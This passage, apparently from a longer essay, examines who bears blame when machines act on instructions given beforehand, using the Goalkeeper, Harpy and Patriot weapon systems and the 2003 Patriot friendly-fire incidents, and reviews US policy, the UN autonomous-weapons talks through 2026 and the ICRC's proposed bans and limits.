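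Participants also considered the human more autonomous than the AI, which accounted for a bit under half of the effect. They seem to have thought that the AI worked within limits set by others, while the human could have acted differently. Another study in the series found no sign that people took responsibility because the AI threatened their self-worth. The researchers did not preregister any of the studies. The scale also forced participants to choose between the two team members, so they couldn't blame the bank's managers or the company that built the AI, as many might have wanted to.

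Neither set of experiments includes a person who gave the machine its instructions and then left, but the results suggest how people might judge one. A drone that follows a height rule has even less discretion than an AI system that assesses loans, so observers would probably attribute its conduct to whoever wrote the rule. That seems fair when the rule itself is at fault, for example because it allows low flight over funerals.

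Blaming the planner is less fair when the fault isn't hers. If her rule is sound but the detector misses someone sitting in the shade, she may still be blamed because her name is on the flight plan. She may never have seen the detector's error rates, or known that an engineer had set its threshold for another customer. Instructing a machine beforehand can therefore make the planner, instead of the operator, the "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

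A planner who expects to escape blame by using a machine is likely to be disappointed too. Fernández Domingos and colleagues review experiments in which people used human intermediaries to behave less generously and deflect the blame. In one of these, punishment shifted to the intermediary. The bank studies suggest that an AI system protects people from blame much less. Vague instructions may therefore make a planner feel less responsible without changing how responsible others think the planner is.

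Blame would match control more closely if the mission's records showed who had decided what. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. For the drone, useful evidence would include the height rule, the detector's threshold and known error rates, and the names of the people who accepted each. An investigator could then distinguish a planner who ignored a high miss rate from one whose supplier never disclosed it.

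## Weapons that act on orders given beforehand: Goalkeeper, Harpy and Patriot

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and investigators had to reconstruct who had decided what. The Patriot is a ground-based air-defense system that classifies the objects its radar detects according to preset rules. Armed forces have used weapons of this kind for decades, so they have far more practical experience with them than with surveillance drones that follow a planner's instructions. The stakes are also higher, because a weapon that misapplies an instruction can kill.

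### Carrying out a decision and making one

Van Diggelen and colleagues leave it to experts to judge where carrying out a moral decision becomes making one, as with their guided torpedo, naval mine and unmanned vessel. One way to judge this is to ask what someone would need to know to predict whom the weapon will hit. For the torpedo, reading the order is usually enough. For the mine, they would need to know which ships with the specified sound will pass while it is armed. For the vessel, they would need to know how its software classifies, for example, a fishing boat whose crew comes close out of curiosity, and even the software's designers may not know that.

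Whether the planner or the mine chooses the target depends on where the mine is laid. If the acoustic signature it is set to detect fits only one class of warship, and only one navy in the region has ships of that class, the planner has practically chosen the target. If the signature also fits merchant ships in the area with similar engines, the mine will select among ships the planner never considered, which comes close to making the decision itself.

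In a briefing paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman raises a more basic objection. She distinguishes a rule in software from a military rule, which always requires interpretation in a specific situation. A mine can't interpret its orders, so it would strike a ship that fits them even if the ship were carrying survivors. The objection is serious wherever the situation can change what the order means, but it matters less for some military uses that leave little to interpret.

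Diplomats needed a more precise distinction, and in September 2026 the chair of their talks put an understanding on record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. It distinguishes between people determining a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, and people giving a system a class of targets within which it determines what to attack. A system that works from a class still counts as autonomous under this understanding.

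Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, makes much the same distinction. The January 2023 version defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Sari (2026), a legal scholar, points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must select those targets.

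Under both definitions, the mine is autonomous and the torpedo isn't. The distinction is clear enough for lawyers, but it doesn't rank weapons by moral risk. A mine that responds to one class of warship in a strait closed to other traffic may endanger fewer civilians than a torpedo aimed at a misidentified ship.

### Goalkeeper: an automatic gun for the open sea

Goalkeeper, a rapid-fire gun made by the defense company Thales, protects a ship from missiles at the last moment and can fire without a human order. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, navies use its autonomous mode only in open water, where falling debris does less harm, and only against fast incoming missiles, which are clearly identifiable.

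Engineers and naval staff decide beforehand what Goalkeeper treats as an incoming missile, and the ship's command decides when to switch on the autonomous mode. The gun then finds the missile, tracks it and fires. The crew can switch the mode off, but they have little time to do so once an attack begins. A missile that comes over the horizon 20 km away at 700 m per second arrives in under 30 seconds, so the crew has most of its control before anything appears on the radar.

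The setting makes automatic fire acceptable. Very few harmless objects fly toward a warship at twice the speed of sound, so nearly everything that fits the physical description "fast and heading for us" also fits the moral description "an attack on the crew". The first is probably a reliable proxy for the second, though Miller doubted that such proxies are ever reliable. The consequences of error also favor automatic fire, since a mistaken burst over empty water usually just wastes ammunition, while a missile that gets through may kill dozens of sailors.

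None of this holds in a harbor, where stray rounds and debris could hit a town and aircraft may be landing nearby. The gun works as before, but the decision to let it fire on its own is no longer a good one. The crew has to remember to switch the mode off, which is easy to include in a checklist because they always know when their ship is entering port.

### Harpy: two hours without supervision

The Harpy, from the Israeli company IAI, is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles in the air until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. Before launch, a human specifies the signature of an enemy radar. The Harpy then searches for up to two hours and attacks a matching radar without further human intervention, which van Diggelen and colleagues describe as "fire and forget". They still consider the human to be in control, provided that his or her anticipatory awareness was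 sufficient and correct.

The signature is what Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) calls a target profile, the set of conditions under which a system applies force. The paper argues that any system that independently identifies and strikes targets must have one, and that operators rely on it to understand what the system can do. The Harpy's profile is fairly easy to understand because civilians have little reason to run a radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles, and neither dusk nor a net thrown over the radar changes the signal it gives off.

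But a signature doesn't show what is next to the radar. The law of war prohibits attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A mobile radar can be in a desert at noon and beside a clinic an hour later, so the person who launches a Harpy has to make this comparison in advance for every place where a matching radar might turn up. An enemy that knows how the weapon works could also put a transmitter with a matching signal next to people it wants the attacker to kill.

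Multiplying the search area by the search time gives a rough measure of how much the planner has to foresee. Searching a 50 by 50 km square for two hours comes to 5,000 square-kilometer-hours. Halving the time reduces this to 2,500, while halving the sides of the square reduces it to 1,250. The measure is crude because an hour over a town requires more foresight than an hour over a salt flat, but it suggests that planners worried about surprises should usually shrink the area first.

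The Harpy partly meets the three demands that Article 36 made in 2013. Launching one is a positive human action that starts a single attack, and the person who launches it can be held accountable. The demand for adequate information about the target area is harder to meet, because the information may be two hours old when the Harpy strikes. Whether it is still adequate depends on how much can change in that time, so this demand is a reason to limit the area and duration of an attack, not to rule out prior instructions altogether.

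### Patriot: rules written for another war

In the early hours of March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. According to the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The Patriot crew checked for an electronic identification signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defense.

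The symbol on the screen came from classification criteria in the Patriot's software. The criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat in Iraq.

It listed several other contributing factors. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had no good link to the wider picture of air traffic. The Tornado's identification system had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for one of the identification modes. The crew's training had covered generic threats but not false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado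 as it changed course.

People formally made the last decision here, but nearly everything they knew about the approaching object came from a rule that others had written long before, and they had neither the time nor the information to question it. Their role was much like that of the operator in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on.

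On April 2, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, describes the incident in his book *Army of None*. The crew had kept the launchers on standby so that the system couldn't fire by itself. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered them to bring the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a decision about whether to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired without a separate order.

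The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, summarized its own inquiry in January 2005. The Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. But the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

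A calculation with an invented error rate shows why. If the criteria mistake one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, they would produce about four false alarms in a war with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights. In a war with 900 missiles and 4,100 friendly flights, they would produce fewer than one false alarm. An operator who trusts every alarm would do well in the second war but kill several allied crews in the first, even though the software is equally accurate in both.

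The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, better identification systems and better exchange of information between units. More involvement alone would not have helped the Tornado much, since the crew that shot it down was already involved. Tighter criteria or an instruction to wait a few more seconds might have helped. The Army could have decided on both before the battery left for Kuwait. The case is therefore a stronger reason to check that old decisions still fit a new place than to avoid deciding in advance.

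It also shows that an inquiry can look beyond the crew operating the weapon, whom observers tend to blame. Most of the factors on the British list were outside the crew's control.

### Conditions under which a weapon's behavior is acceptable

Goalkeeper's crew has to know when the ship has left the setting in which automatic fire is acceptable. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) develops a general concept for such a setting, the moral operational design domain. It extends a term from the car industry, where an operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, under which an automated driving system is designed to work. Outside these conditions, the human driver is responsible.

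The moral version covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer can injure somebody, but we know from common sense that its acceptable use is to hammer nails. For a complicated system, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to study the setting, consult the people affected, and then state the domain explicitly. They also want designers to build in ways of keeping the system inside that domain.

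How well this works depends on the kind of boundary:

- Physical boundaries are the easiest to enforce, for example by geofencing.
- For boundaries on how a system interacts with people, they suggest something like flight envelope protection, the software that prevents a pilot from commanding a maneuver outside an aircraft's limits.
- Moral boundaries are the hardest. Designers could try to guarantee that bad outcomes stay below some probability, but such guarantees may fail in the real world.

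They expect the moral boundaries to remain blurred, because people disagree and much of what matters can't be quantified. So they want humans, not the machine, to decide whether the system should ever leave its domain and whether anyone should use it in a given setting.

Conditions in Kuwait were within the Patriot's technical domain, since the system detected and destroyed missiles there. But they were probably outside its moral domain, because its criteria were very broad, the sky was crowded and the battery was cut off from the wider air picture. No one seems to have had the job of checking this before the battery went on duty.

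Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also require that people's responsibility not exceed their authority, and that their authority not exceed their ability. The Patriot crew had the authority to fire but not the ability to tell a missile from a Tornado. A Goalkeeper crew is better off because it only has to decide whether the ship is in open water. The person who launches a Harpy has both authority and ability at launch but loses them immediately afterward. By this standard, that person can fairly be held responsible for the choice of area, time and signature, but not for a change that no careful planner could have foreseen.

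A domain is of little use if nobody can tell when the weapon has left it. A Harpy can measure time and position, but it can't detect that a column of refugees has stopped beside the radar. Planners should therefore set conditions that the machine or the crew can check, and make them narrow enough that dangers nobody can check for are unlikely. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest, for instance, allowing armed ground robots on open battlefields but not in cities, where civilians are more likely to be present. They add that if a system can do great harm and is too unpredictable in every setting, its domain is empty, which amounts to a ban.

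### Limits in policy and law

Governments have begun to write such domains into rules. Van Diggelen and colleagues quote Directive 3000.09 as requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase doesn't specify when they must exercise that judgment, so it permits prior control. The 2023 directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further input.

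The directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It exempts some supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks and that target objects, not people. The exemption makes sense for Goalkeeper. A Patriot defending a base against missiles seems to qualify too, but the accidents of 2003 show that a defensive weapon can need a thorough review, particularly when it moves to a new theater.

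The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has worked under the treaty on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's chair asked delegations whether people can, in some situations, exercise judgment and control indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target", as they would under the advance split.

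The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, points toward yes, under conditions. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and would have states restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. Each of these restrictions is a moral decision that people make before the weapon acts. Here is how they would apply to the three systems:

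| Restriction | Goalkeeper | Harpy | Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Fast incoming missiles | Radars with a chosen signature | Missiles, as the preset criteria defined them |
| Duration | While the autonomous mode is on | Up to two hours | While the battery is on duty |
| Area | The sea around the ship | What it can reach, or a smaller area that the planner sets | The airspace around the battery |
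| Number of engagements | Several | One | Several |
| Way to stop it | The crew switches the mode off | The search time runs out | The crew withholds fire or keeps the launchers on standby |

The draft would also forbid using a weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law of war requires. This would make anticipatory awareness a legal duty. The draft's provision on stopping a weapon is more permissive. States should make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. A timer would apparently be enough, so a weapon that nobody can call back could comply.

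The Patriot would also have satisfied most of these restrictions. It was supposed to shoot only at missiles, in a limited airspace and with a crew present. The restriction on targets failed because the software's definition of a missile was too broad. The law of war mainly protects civilians and people who can no longer fight, not allied pilots. The draft's less prominent provisions on realistic testing, training, and people's tendency to trust automation too much would have addressed the causes of those accidents more directly.

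### The Red Cross position and the talks of 2026

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In a position from March, the ICRC (2026) would prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and autonomous weapons that target humans directly. It would limit all other autonomous weapons by type of target and by the duration, scale and geographic scope of their operation.

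In a working paper for the experts' final session in August, the ICRC also proposed restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature". The law of war lets an object become a legitimate target through its nature, location, purpose or use. A warship is military by nature, whereas a school is a target only while troops use it. The proposal suits orders given beforehand because it limits machines to targets whose status is unlikely to change between the order and the attack.

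Goalkeeper would pass these tests easily. The Harpy would pass the test on targets if the signature belonged to a military radar. But since 2021 the ICRC has also called for effective human supervision and timely intervention and deactivation, and nobody can supervise the kind of Harpy described here. This requirement is hard to reconcile with weapons that armed forces want because they still work if the radio link fails.

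The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Their definition covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it. Sari calls this definition a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", but the final one requires only that they operate together. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third unit fire, and these roles may change with the circumstances. Sari concludes that people may not be able to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. That would also be a problem for planners, who can hardly limit a weapon without knowing which parts it will consist of.

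States also weakened the text late in the process. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Austrian delegate complains that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, reports that the lost text included wording on human control and protection. But the chair told the conference that the report specifies how people exercise control and judgment, so some requirement of control remained.

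It is still unclear how strict the requirement is. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated its own interpretation before the adoption, saying that the text does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use and that it permits autonomous functions within mission parameters a human has previously authorized. No delegation responded at that point. If other states accept this interpretation, prior control will be lawful, and states will instead dispute how narrow the parameters must be.

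On November 21, the convention's 128 member states agreed to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some had objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president said the work should establish which weapons the law of war can forbid and which it can regulate. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by 2026, according to UNODA's *What are LAWS?*

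### Whether to allow such weapons

The case for allowing these weapons within limits is strongest for Goalkeeper, since a ban would leave a crew to die from a missile that no human could stop in time. Van Diggelen and colleagues extend the argument to land warfare, asking whether it is moral to expose soldiers to direct fire because a robot doesn't meet the requirement of human control under every possible condition. Russia told the review conference's preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. But even if they can reduce harm, that doesn't make restrictions unnecessary, because a weapon that reduces harm in open water may increase it in a city.

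Supporters also argue that people remain responsible for what these weapons do. The US delegation argued in a statement to the talks, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), that machines "are not intervening moral agents", so people remain responsible for decisions to use them. This principle is right, and it fits well with having humans make the moral decisions in advance, but it doesn't guarantee that an investigator can find the responsible person. In the Tornado case, the relevant decisions were spread over engineers, trainers, planners and a crew that had a minute to decide.

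Opponents argue that warfare is changing faster than the rules. The coalition Stop Killer Robots called the November mandate "watered-down" and pointed out that armies are already using such technology. Their case is strongest for weapons that target people. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues for prohibiting these but adds that a ban alone would not be enough. A fighter who surrenders seconds before an attack is no longer a legitimate target. Limiting machines to attacking objects such as radars reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a Harpy would kill a radar's operators even if they had surrendered.

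A total ban would be difficult to verify. As van Diggelen and colleagues point out, an inspector can test a shell for a banned chemical but can't tell whether a weapon is under human control by examining it, because that depends on how and where people use it. Limits would also be hard to verify, since an army can change a two-hour search limit in software overnight. Verifying either kind of rule would probably depend on records of what people ordered and what the weapon did.

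The ICRC's combination of bans and limits seems better than either extreme. It would keep Goalkeeper, rule out machines that hunt people, and force a serious debate about the Harpy. It is less convincing on lawful, familiar weapons that run on old settings. The drafters have two years in which they could add a duty to review a weapon's preset criteria before every deployment, against the traffic, enemy and civilians expected there. In early 2003, such a review would have required an army to estimate how many of the objects descending toward Kuwait were likely to be Iraqi missiles.
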